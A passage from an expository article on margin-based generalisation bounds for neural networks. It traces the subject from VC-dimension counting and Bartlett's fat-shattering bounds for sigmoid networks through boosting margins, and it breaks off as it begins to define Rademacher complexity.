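# Margin-Based Generalisation Bounds for Neural Networks: From Bartlett's Sigmoid Networks to Norm Bounds for Deep ReLU Networks

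## Training error, test error and why counting weights was not enough

A margin-based generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a classifier, a function that sorts inputs such as images into categories, can err on new data. The limit depends on the share of training examples that the classifier gets right by a clear margin and on the size of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Such bounds matter for neural networks because a network often has far more weights than training examples, and in that case an older theory based on counting weights gives no guarantee. Peter Bartlett brought the idea to neural networks in 1996. His paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* proved a bound for one family of networks that holds however many weights they have.

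An unknown probability distribution generates pairs (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and y is its correct label. A learner receives n independent pairs from this distribution as training examples. The training error of a classifier is the share of these examples that it labels wrongly, and its true error is the probability that it labels a fresh pair wrongly. Nobody can compute the true error without knowing the distribution, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. As Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, this means that when the training error is zero, the true error equals the gap. A test set measures the gap without explaining it, so researchers look for bounds that identify which properties of a network keep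 the gap small.

A classifier fixed before seeing the data errs on each training example independently, with probability equal to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, then keeps the gap between training error and true error below √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training examples. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, that is half a percentage point. But training picks its classifier after seeing the data, and among a great many candidates some will fit the sample by luck. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and true error are close for every function in a class at once, and therefore for whichever one training picks. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, calls it the most widely used tool in the deep learning literature.

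To get this guarantee for a finite class of M classifiers, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds up their failure probabilities and obtains a gap of at most √((ln(2M) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). The bound depends on M only through its logarithm. A network with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22p. Even this first bound therefore depends on the number of weights, and it falls below 1 only when n exceeds roughly 11p.

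The networks in question have layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁ and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to each of the resulting numbers. Each number is the output of one unit, and the weights entering that unit form one row of the matrix. The second layer takes these outputs as its input, and so on through L layers:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W₁x) …))

The width h is the largest number of units in any layer. The theory of the 1990s dealt mostly with sigmoid units, whose activation is an S-shaped function with bounded output, such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Later work turned to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, whose activation max(0, z) keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many units also add a constant, which is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With two classes, the network has one output,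 and its sign is the prediction. With more classes, it has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

### VC dimension and its bound

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, so its members cannot be counted. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible assignment of plus and minus labels to them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, it is d + 1. The number of parameters does not always indicate the VC dimension. The class sign(sin(ax)) has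 only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave with a high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

What makes the definition useful is a combinatorial fact, the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A class of VC dimension k produces at most (en/k)^k labellings of n points once n is larger than k, where unrestricted functions would produce 2^n. The logarithm of this much smaller count can then do the work that ln M did for finite classes. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state a refined version of the result, in which c is an absolute constant:

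true error ≤ training error + c·√(VC dimension / n)

The inequality holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Their short statement leaves out a confidence term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), which belongs on the right-hand side.)

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to networks of threshold units, whose outputs are only +1 or −1. On n points, the first unit can produce only a limited number of labellings. Each labelling fixes the inputs of the next unit, which can also produce only a limited number, so the product of these counts bounds the number of labellings the whole network can produce. For p weights and u units, the VC dimension is therefore at most 2p·log₂(eu). If a network fits all but a fraction ε/2 of about (p/ε)·log(u/ε) examples, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of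 new ones. Conversely, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm that uses fewer than about p/ε examples will fail on some distributions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 90 per cent accuracy requires ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb already in use that Baum and Haussler thought worked fairly well in practice. With their constants, a network with a million weights and a thousand units would need about four billion examples for the same accuracy, though they made no serious effort to keep the constants small. They left the extension to sigmoid units as a conjecture.

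Sharper estimates of the VC dimension could not remove the dependence on p, the number of weights. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, showed that the dimension is at least proportional to p for two-layer threshold networks and some three-layer ones. For ReLU networks, it also grows with the depth L. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, placed the largest VC dimension between constant multiples of pL·log(p/L) and pL·log p. Their lower-bound construction stores the desired labels in the binary digits of the first layer's weights, which make up most of the weights in the network. Later layers read the labels out through very steep units, whose incoming weights are of size 1/τ for some tiny τ. The shattering networks in this proof therefore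 have enormous weights, and a trained network need not resemble them.

If the VC dimension is one million and n is 60,000, the number of training images in the MNIST handwritten digit collection, then √(1,000,000/60,000) is about 4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even if c is as small as 1. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take 100 million examples. Baum and Haussler's requirement of ten examples per weight is milder because their analysis covers networks with very few training mistakes, for which the required sample grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². Real networks do far better than these figures suggest. For example, Hardt and Recht report a network with 1,649,402 weights, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. It made no training errors and still classified 85.75 per cent of test images correctly, with both of the usual precautions against overfitting switched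 off.

Bartlett had already noted in 1996 that networks often succeeded with training sets considerably smaller than their number of weights. He also recalled that if a learner and its error estimate use only the proportion of training examples misclassified, then for some distributions nobody can improve the VC term by more than logarithmic factors. A better bound therefore has to use more information from the training set than the number of mistakes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) add in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that if a class can fit every labelling of the sample, as experiments with random labels suggest standard networks can, then an analysis that counts labellings cannot distinguish it from the class of all functions.

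Researchers still study bounds based on parameter counting. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) distinguishes bounds that scale mainly with network size, and usually depend only logarithmically on weight norms, from bounds that scale with powers of the norms. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes VC bounds as intractable or vacuous for deep networks, and norm-based bounds as generally vacuous too.

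### Margins, and why they need a scale

A count of mistakes leaves out how far each output lies from the decision boundary. With two classes, and y equal to +1 or −1, the margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. With more classes, it is the correct class's output minus the largest other output. If the outputs for three classes are 2, 0.5 and −1, the margin is 1.5 when the first class is correct and −1.5 when the second is. For γ > 0, the margin error at γ is the share of training examples with a margin below γ, including all those the classifier gets wrong.

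Ordinary training tends to produce margins as a by-product. Bartlett considered networks trained to bring their outputs close to the targets +1 and −1. If the average squared distance from the target is s, then for any γ less than 1, at most a share s/(1 − γ)² of the examples can have a margin below γ. For example, if s is 0.01, at most 4 per cent of the examples can have a margin below 0.5.

However, the size of a margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights. Suppose a two-class network has margins of 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 on five training examples. Its training error is 1/5 and its margin error at 0.5 is 3/5. Multiplying the output layer's weights by 10 changes the margins to 30, 12, 4, 1 and −5. Every prediction stays the same, but the margin error at 0.5 falls to 1/5. A bound that depended only on the margins and n would therefore improve without any change in the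 classifier, and larger multiples would bring its complexity term arbitrarily close to zero, so no such bound can hold. The solution is to use a normalised margin, which is the margin divided by a measure of weight size and is unchanged by the rescaling.

The problem also appears in practice. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained the same image-recognition architecture on true labels and on random ones. The raw margins were similar, even though a network cannot generalise from random labels. The two sets of margins separated only after normalisation.

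### Measuring the size of the weights

There are several ways to measure a weight matrix, and much of the later theory depends on which one a proof can use. As an example, let W be the 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), where each row holds the weights into one unit.

| Norm | Definition | Value for W |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit ℓ1 norm | Sum of the absolute weights entering one unit | 7 for the first unit, 5 for the second |
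| Spectral norm | Largest factor by which W stretches a vector | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| (2,1) norm | Sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Here, an upper bound A on the per-unit ℓ1 norm must be at least 7. W stretches the vector (1, 3) the most, sending it to (15, 15), while (1, 0) grows only by a factor of 3. The norms hardly differ on a matrix this small, but they differ much more on a wide layer. The identity matrix of width h, which copies its input, has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm √h and (2,1) norm h. At width 10,000 these are 1, 100 and 10,000.

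A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by any distance t moves its output by at most Kt. The spectral norm has a special role because it is the smallest such K for multiplication by a matrix. For an activation, the smallest K, denoted ρ, is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constants multiply when functions are composed, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms and the ρ of each activation. A two-class network with Lipschitz constant K keeps its prediction on an example with margin γ if the input moves by less than γ/K.

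Products also suit ReLU networks because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing another's by 10 changes neither the network's function nor the product of its layers' norms. The same rescaling can change the sum of the norms.

### The general form of a margin bound

Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bounds that follow share one pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network in the class,

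true error ≤ margin error at γ + (weight size × input size) / (γ√n) + confidence term

The input size is usually B, the largest norm of any input, and the confidence term is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). Raising γ shrinks the middle term but counts more training examples as errors. Many versions of the theorem hold for all values of γ at once, so one can choose the best value after training. Rescaling the output layer does not improve the bound, because it multiplies the weight size and the margins by the same factor.

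Linear classifiers, which output the weighted sum w·x, are the simplest case. The weight size is the Euclidean length of w, and the middle term in Hardt and Recht's version of the bound is 4 × (length of w) × B/(γ√n). If w has length 5, B and γ are both 1 and n is 60,000, this term is about 0.08. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so the term is the same whether the input has ten coordinates or ten million.

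For deep networks, the weight size is typically a product over layers, sometimes with a correction factor, and can be very large. In the theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the middle term is R‖X‖/(γn), up to logarithms, where R is their measure of weight size and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. Since ‖X‖ is at most B√n, this term fits the pattern above. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) also centres on the ratio of weight complexity to margin, and describes training as usually seeking a trade-off between the two.

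The early bounds depend more steeply on γ than the general form above. Bartlett's 1996 theorem replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, a version that requires every labelling of the points to be achieved with a margin of at least γ at each point. For networks with bounded weights in every layer, his estimate of this dimension grows as 1/γ^(2L), where L is the number of layers. The bound takes the square root of the dimension, so its complexity term grows as 1/γ^L. Halving the margin therefore multiplies that term by 4 in a two-layer network and by 1,024 in a ten-layer one, compared with 2 in the general form.

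## Bartlett's theorem for sigmoid networks, 1996 to 1998

Bartlett's bound contains high powers of 1/γ because its proof treats the network one layer at a time. The proof combines a general theorem, which bounds error in terms of a function class's fat-shattering dimension, with an estimate of that dimension for networks with small weights. Both the theorem and the estimate had precursors in work on linear classifiers.

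### Large margins before 1996

In a 1982 book, Vladimir Vapnik proposed that the size of a classifier's output, as well as its sign, could improve an estimate of its error. According to Bartlett, Vapnik's results covered only linear classifiers and bounded the error on a particular test sample using the outputs on both the training and test inputs. In 1996, John Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony extended these results to new data, with a bound that needed only the outputs on the training examples. They then extended the result to general classes of functions, for classifiers that make no training errors.

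Vapnik and colleagues were meanwhile developing the support vector machine, which in its basic form picks the linear classifier that maximises the smallest margin on the training data, relative to the length of its weight vector. Anthony and Bartlett (1999) note in *Neural Network Learning* that finding this classifier is a quadratic optimisation problem with convex constraints, solvable in polynomial time. An algorithm could therefore maximise the margin directly.

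Gurvits and Koiran had studied neural networks with one hidden layer of threshold units in 1995. If the absolute output weights sum to at most A, their estimate of the fat-shattering dimension grows as A²d²/γ², up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of hidden units. The theory still lacked a treatment of sigmoid units and deeper networks, and an error bound that tolerates some training mistakes.

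### The fat-shattering dimension

Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, credit the fat-shattering dimension to Kearns and Schapire. A class of real-valued functions γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_k if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_k such that, however each point is marked "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least r_i + γ at every x_i marked "above" and at most r_i − γ at every x_i marked "below". The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It never increases as γ grows.

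The VC dimension depends only on the signs of the outputs, not on their distance from zero, so it can be infinite even when the fat-shattering dimension is small. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can cross zero any number of times if its oscillations are small enough. The class of all such functions can therefore produce any labelling of any finite set, and its VC dimension is infinite. To γ-shatter two points, the class must contain one function that is high at the first and low at the second, and another that does the opposite. Whatever the thresholds are, one of these functions must change by at least 2γ between the points, so the points must be at least 2γ apart. At γ = 0.1, at most six such points fit in the interval, and fat(0.1) is 6.

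Two-layer networks of unlimited width behave in the same way. Bartlett's 1993 lower bound implies that two-layer threshold networks of unlimited width have infinite VC dimension. Limiting the output weights does not change this, because dividing them all by the same positive number leaves the sign of every output unchanged. The division does shrink the outputs, however, which makes it harder for them to clear the thresholds by γ. With limited output weights, the fat-shattering dimension is therefore finite at every scale.

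For linear functions w·x, with w of length at most V and inputs of length at most B, a short argument gives

fat(γ) ≤ (VB/γ)²

Suppose the class γ-shatters k points, and attach a plus or minus sign to each. Then for some w, w·xᵢ is at least γ above the threshold for each point with a plus sign and at least γ below it for each point with a minus sign. Adding these k inequalities shows that w·(±x₁ ± … ± x_k) is at least kγ plus the signed sum of the thresholds. We can assume that the signed sum of the thresholds is not negative, because reversing all the signs makes a negative sum positive without changing the length of ±x₁ ± … ± x_k. Since w has length at most V, the signed sum of the points has length at least kγ/V for every choice of signs. But if the signs are chosen independently at random, the average squared length of this sum is the sum of the points' squared lengths, which is at most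 kB². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most B√k. So kγ/V ≤ B√k, which rearranges to the bound k ≤ (BV/γ)², and this does not depend on the input dimension d.

### From the dimension to an error bound

Bartlett's first theorem applies to any class of real-valued functions. Fix γ between 0 and 1, and let k = fat(γ/16). With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

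true error < margin error at γ + √[(2/n)·(k·ln(50en/k)·log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))]

For k = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the first logarithm is 14.1 and the second is 26.9, which makes the inner bracket about 3,800 and the penalty 0.28. The confidence term ln(4/δ) contributes only 4.4 of the 3,800. Reducing the penalty to 0.10 takes a million examples.

The proof first clips every output to the range from −γ to γ, which changes neither the predictions nor the margin error at γ. It then introduces a second sample of n examples and considers how a function could do well on the first sample and badly on the second. Suppose two functions f and g stay within γ/2 of each other on all 2n inputs. Wherever f has a margin of γ, g has a margin of at least γ/2, and wherever f makes a mistake, g has a margin below γ/2. A finite set of functions can therefore represent the whole class if every function in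 the class lies within γ/2 of one in the set. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number.

Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for a single representative, a large difference between the two samples is very unlikely when examples are randomly exchanged between them. The proof then adds up the failure probabilities over all representatives, as for a finite class. Bartlett bounded the covering number using a lemma of Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler, which is a real-valued analogue of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A class of VC dimension k has about n^k labellings of n points, whereas the bound on the covering number has an extra logarithm in the exponent and is about n^(k·log n).

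The proof in the journal version, Bartlett's *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998), has 34 and 578 where the conference paper has 50 and 1250. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) gives the new constants when it reuses the proof. With them, the example gives 0.27 instead of 0.28. *Margin-based error bound with the fat-shattering dimension*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, shows step by step where they come from. Rounding the clipped outputs to multiples of γ/8 leaves 17 possible values, and the constants are 2 × 17 = 34 and 2 × 17² = 578. The 1996 constants have the same form, with 25 in place of 17.

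The theorem requires γ to be fixed in advance, but the best choice depends on the margins that training produces. The journal version removes this restriction. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) quotes the result, in which k becomes fat(γ/32) and the confidence term becomes ln(8/(γδ)). The method is to apply the theorem to a sequence of shrinking scales, give each a share of δ, and round any other γ to a scale in the sequence. The change in the logarithm is negligible, but the finer scale can make the bound much larger. For Lipschitz functions of d inputs, the dimension grows as (1/γ)^d, so evaluating it at γ/32 introduces a factor of 32^d.

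The scale γ/16 loosens the bound considerably even for linear classifiers. No margin can exceed VB, so the estimate (VB/γ)² is at least 1 for any attained margin, and at scale γ/16 it is at least 256. A value of k as low as 10 is still possible when there are few inputs, because linear functions of d inputs never have a fat-shattering dimension above d. With k = 256 and the 1996 constants, the penalty drops below 1 only when n reaches about 160,000. At the same n and the same ratio of VB to γ, the complexity term in Hardt and Recht's version of the linear bound would be 0.01. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* later reduced the number of examples needed for linear classifiers by a factor of log²n. It also reduced the constants to 9 or 18, from about 1,000 in the earlier papers that stated them. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved the first bound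 for linear classifiers that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the share of examples attaining it, n and δ.

The square root in the penalty comes from allowing training mistakes. The earlier theorem for classifiers without any, which Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, restate with constants, has no square root:

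true error ≤ (2/n)·(k·log₂(8en/k)·log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ)), where k = fat(γ/8)

For k = 10 and the same n and δ, this gives 0.077, compared with 0.28. However, γ is now the smallest margin in the training set, so a single example with a small margin can make the bound useless. Bartlett's theorem lets such examples count as errors instead, but it counts an example that just misses the margin the same as one that the classifier gets badly wrong.

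Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini proposed a compromise that penalises each example according to how far its margin falls below γ. Up to logarithms, their bound is (fat(γ/16) + D²/γ²)/n, where D² is the sum of the squared shortfalls. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples have margin 0.9γ and the rest have at least γ. Those 1,000 examples add 0.01 to the error bound in Bartlett's theorem, whereas in the compromise they add 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the numerator. Another remedy is to multiply the main part of the penalty by the square root of the margin error, which makes it nearly vanish when almost every example has a large margin. Bartlett stated a version of this in 1998 without proof, but suggested building on published arguments. Cortes and colleagues found those arguments incomplete and supplied a full proof in 2020.

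Bartlett reports a lower bound showing that the general theorem is optimal up to logarithmic factors for the function classes in his paper. Later research has improved results for the closely related problem of uniform convergence for real-valued functions. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) removed a squared logarithm from a bound of Bartlett and Long. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) established convergence at the optimal scale, where earlier proofs had lost a constant factor by using packing numbers.

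The lower bound limits the error in terms of the fat-shattering dimension, so it does not imply that an estimate of that dimension for a particular kind of network is tight. According to *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), the lower bounds on the dimension of neural networks in Anthony and Bartlett's book depend on the network's size or input dimension and do not cover networks with limited norms.

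### Why the number of hidden units drops out

Bartlett's second theorem estimates the dimension of a weighted sum of functions from the dimension of the functions themselves. Let F be a class of functions with values between −M/2 and M/2. It must contain the zero function and, along with each function, its negative. Let H contain every sum w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N of functions from F, with any number of terms N, whose absolute weights add up to at most A. If F has dimension k = fat(γ/(32A)), and k is at least 1, then H satisfies

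fat(γ) ≤ c·(M²A²k/γ²)·log₂(MAk/γ)

for some constant c. In a two-layer network, F contains the functions that a hidden unit can compute, N is the number of hidden units and A limits the per-unit ℓ1 norm of the output unit. The right-hand side does not contain N.

The reason is a lemma that Bartlett and others attribute to Bernard Maurey, which shows that a short average can approximate a weighted sum of any length. Suppose an output unit has weights w₁, …, w_N whose absolute values add up to A, and the hidden units' outputs lie between −b and b. If we pick hidden unit i with probability |w_i|/A and multiply its output by A and the sign of w_i, the expected value of the result is exactly the weighted sum. If we draw q units independently in this way and average the results, the expected squared error is at most A²b²/q at any input, and so also on average over the training inputs. At least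 one choice of q units must therefore have an average squared error of at most A²b²/q over the training inputs.

For example, let A = 10 and b = 1, with a target root-mean-square error of 0.5. Then q = (10/0.5)² = 400 units are enough, each with an output weight of ±0.025, however many hidden units the original network had. Bartlett used this lemma to count two-layer networks, after Jones and Barron had used it in the early 1990s to study how well such networks can approximate functions.

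To do so, he first needs a cover of F, a finite set of representatives such that every hidden-unit function lies close to one of them on the training inputs. If F has fat-shattering dimension k at the relevant scale, the lemma of Alon and colleagues limits the logarithm of the number of representatives to about k·log²n. The proof then approximates any function in H in two steps. It replaces each hidden-unit function by its representative, which moves the weighted sum by at most A times the distance between them, and then applies Maurey's lemma to the sum of representatives. Allowing an error of γ/2 for each step, it needs averages of about q = M²A²/γ² representatives. From a set of S representatives one can form at most S^q such averages, so the logarithm of the covering number of H is at most about

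(M²A²/γ²) × k·log²n

The last step converts this count back into a dimension. Suppose H can 4γ-shatter k′ points. It then contains 2^k′ functions, one for each pattern of "above" and "below", and any two of them differ by at least 8γ at every point where their patterns disagree. If two of these functions are within an average distance γ of the same representative, they are within 2γ of each other on average, so their patterns agree on at least three quarters of the points. Few patterns are that similar to any given one, so any cover needs exponentially many members, at least 2^(k′/32) in the lemma that Bartlett uses. But the upper bound on the logarithm of the covering number grows only as log²k′ when n = k′, so k′ is at most of order M²A²k/γ², up to logarithms.

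A sharper form of Maurey's lemma helps little when the network has many inputs. Anthony and Bartlett explain that with this form, the logarithm of the covering number for two-layer networks grows as (1/ε)^(2d/(d+1)) instead of (1/ε)², where ε is the accuracy of the cover and d is the number of inputs. The exponent falls from 2 to 1 for a single input, but only to 1.997 for an image with 784 pixels.

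### The results for two and more layers

Applying the second theorem once per layer gives the network bounds. B is an upper limit on the absolute value of each input coordinate, and A is an upper limit on the ℓ1 norm of each unit's weights.

The argument starts with the zero function and the 2d functions that return one input coordinate or its negative, all with values between −B and B. Shattering k points requires 2^k different functions, so the dimension of this set is at most about log d. Applying the theorem once gives a dimension of order A²B²·log d/γ² for weighted sums of the inputs. Passing the sums through a sigmoid changes this by at most a constant factor, because the sigmoid is Lipschitz.

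For the second layer, the theorem multiplies the dimension of the hidden units by A²/γ², but it measures that dimension at the finer scale γ/(32A). Putting γ/(32A) in place of γ in the expression for the hidden units turns A²B²·log d/γ² into a constant times A⁴B²·log d/γ². Multiplying by A²/γ² gives, up to logarithms in A, B and 1/γ,

fat(γ) ≈ B²A⁶·log d/γ⁴

Each further layer repeats these two operations. The multiplication always contributes A²/γ². The finer scale contributes another factor of A for every power of 1/γ already present, which is 2(i − 1) of them at layer i. Layer i therefore raises the exponent of A by 2i, and the exponents add up to 2 + 4 + … + 2L = L(L+1). For L layers the estimate is

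fat(γ) ≈ B²(cA)^(L(L+1))·log d/γ^(2L)

and the penalty in the error bound grows as the square root of this divided by n. Anthony and Bartlett's textbook version, which assumes that B equals the largest output of a unit, has 2ρ in place of the constant c, where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation.

| Layers L | Growth of the dimension | Growth of the penalty | Effect on the penalty of doubling A |
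|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A²/γ² | A/γ | × 2 |
| 2 | A⁶/γ⁴ | A³/γ² | × 8 |
| 3 | A¹²/γ⁶ | A⁶/γ³ | × 64 |
| 5 | A³⁰/γ¹⁰ | A¹⁵/γ⁵ | × 32,768 |
| 10 | A¹¹⁰/γ²⁰ | A⁵⁵/γ¹⁰ | × 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

If the first-layer weights have no limit, the recursion can start one layer later, because linear functions of d inputs have dimension at most d whatever the size of their weights. For two layers this gives a bound of A²d/γ², a factor of d smaller than Gurvits and Koiran's. The network's dimension then grows with d as a linear classifier's would. Bartlett relates this to the sigmoid being almost straight near zero. A network with small weights stays in that region and behaves much like a linear function.

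The abstract of the 1998 paper summarises the two-layer penalty as A³·√(log d/n), treating γ as fixed and omitting logarithms of A and n. For the MNIST digits, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, this expression is 0.08 when A = 2 and 1.3 when A = 5. The true constants make the penalty much larger. Evaluating the dimension at γ/16 instead of γ multiplies it by 16² = 256, which alone makes the bound vacuous even for A = 2. The theorem is useful for showing which quantities matter, not for the error rates it certifies.

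Anthony and Bartlett also estimate the fat-shattering dimension from the number of weights p. For a fixed depth, this estimate grows as p·ln(pA/γ), so it depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights. Neither estimate is always better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a two-layer network with A = 5, B = 1 and γ = 0.5 has B²A⁶/γ⁴ = 250,000, so the estimate based on weight size is smaller only above about 250,000 weights. With A = 2, the threshold is about 1,000. The title of Bartlett's paper is therefore right for large networks with small weights, whose success the older theory could not explain.

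The method also applies to other models built from a fixed number of bounded weighted sums and Lipschitz functions, such as radial basis function networks. The output of each unit in these networks depends on the distance between the input and a stored centre.

### Squared error, weight decay and early stopping

Networks in the 1990s were typically trained to minimise squared error, not to maximise margins. The earlier limit of s/(1 − γ)² on the margin error, where s is the average squared error, connects the two. It holds because every example with a margin below γ contributes more than (1 − γ)² to the total. The general theorem then becomes

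true error ≤ s/(1 − γ)² + penalty at γ

For s = 0.01, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the first term from 1.6 to 4 per cent. The same change divides the penalty by about 6 in a two-layer network, where the penalty grows as 1/γ². A moderately large γ is better unless n is very large.

Since the penalty increases with A, a learner should try to keep both the squared error and the weights small. Bartlett made this precise by dividing δ among a sequence of weight limits, as he did with values of γ, so that the bound holds for all of them at once. Minimising the bound then means minimising the sum of the training error estimate and a term that increases with the weights. Practitioners were already doing something similar with weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training objective. Early stopping starts with weights near zero and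 ends training before they can grow large.

Bartlett presented his result as support for both techniques, but the support is qualitative. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, whereas the theorem uses the sum of their absolute values at each unit, and it doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Anthony and Bartlett add that a method that minimises an upper bound can choose badly on problems where the bound is loose. Bartlett also made his 1996 explanation of why networks generalise conditional on trained networks having small weights and small squared error, but he reported no measurements of either in that paper.

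### The cost of width, depth and unbounded units

The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula, but A can depend on it. A unit with 10,000 incoming weights of size 0.01 has a weight vector with Euclidean length 1 but ℓ1 norm 100, and in a two-layer network A³ is then a million. If the weights have size 1/√h, where h is the width, A grows as √h. The bound is independent of width only for networks in which the total absolute weight into each unit stays fixed as the layer gets wider, for instance because most of the weights are close to zero.

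The proof also relies on activations with bounded output. Each application of the second theorem involves the range M of the functions in the layer below, and for sigmoid units M is the same constant in every layer. A ReLU has no fixed upper limit, and its output after i layers can be as large as A^i·B, so the same argument would introduce further powers of A.

The bound's dependence on depth is the most severe of these limits. The proof builds each layer's cover from the cover of the layer below and loses scale at each step, so the loss compounds with depth. Bartlett's lower bound does not show that this loss is unavoidable, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko later obtained a milder dependence on depth for the same ℓ1-bounded networks in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*.

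## Simpler proofs and milder dependence on depth, 1998 to 2002

Simpler proofs came from research on boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, called base classifiers, by weighted vote. Such a vote has the form of a two-layer network, with the base classifiers as hidden units and the voting weights as output weights. The voting weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so Bartlett's theorem applies with A = 1 at the output unit.

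### Boosting and the margins of a vote

AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, trains base classifiers one after another, each time putting most weight on the examples where the vote of the classifiers trained so far has the smallest margin. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran it on a letter-recognition data set with decision trees as base classifiers. A single tree misclassified 13.8 per cent of the test examples. A vote of five trees made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 trees the vote contained more than two million decision nodes, yet its test error had fallen to 3.1 per cent. An earlier analysis by Freund and Schapire, based on Baum and Haussler's methods, had predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

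Although the training error stayed at zero after the fifth round, the margins kept growing. The margin of a vote is the total weight of the trees that choose the correct class, minus the largest total for any other class. It lies between −1 and 1 and needs no further normalisation. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7 per cent after five rounds to zero after 100.

Schapire and colleagues proved a bound that depends on these margins. For two classes and M possible base classifiers, every weighted vote satisfies, with high probability,

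true error ≤ margin error at γ + a term of order √(ln n · ln M / (nγ²))

plus a confidence term. The number of trees in the vote does not appear. As in Maurey's lemma, the proof replaces the full vote with an equal vote of q base classifiers drawn at random. On any one example, the chance that the small vote's margin exceeds the full vote's by more than γ/2 is at most e^(−qγ²/8), which is 0.2 per cent for γ = 0.5 and q = 200. There are at most M^q small votes, so the counting argument for finite classes applies to them.

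Another theorem explains why AdaBoost produces large margins. Suppose there are two classes and every base classifier errs on 30 per cent of the reweighted examples. The bound on the share of training examples with a margin of 0.1 or less is multiplied by 0.956 each round, reaching 1.1 per cent after 100 rounds. In practice, the base classifiers' errors tend to rise towards one half over successive rounds, so the bound falls more slowly.

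The margin account explains boosting only qualitatively. With a million possible base classifiers, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the complexity term is about 0.32, and Schapire and colleagues called their bounds too loose for quantitative predictions. They also reported evidence that larger margins do not always help. Leo Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, had modified AdaBoost's votes to maximise the smallest training margin, and test error rose more often than not. In one of Breiman's experiments, test error rose even though every training margin had increased. That result does not contradict the theorem, because the data set had only 351 examples, too few for the theorem to give a useful bound.

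### Rademacher and Gaussian complexity

The proof for boosting still approximates the class by a finite set, which introduces a logarithmic factor into the bound. *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko circulated in 2000, avoids this step by measuring how well a class can fit random noise. Bartlett and Mendelson developed the same approach in 2002.

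Attach an independent random sign sᵢ, plus or minus 1 with equal probability, to each training input xᵢ. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is

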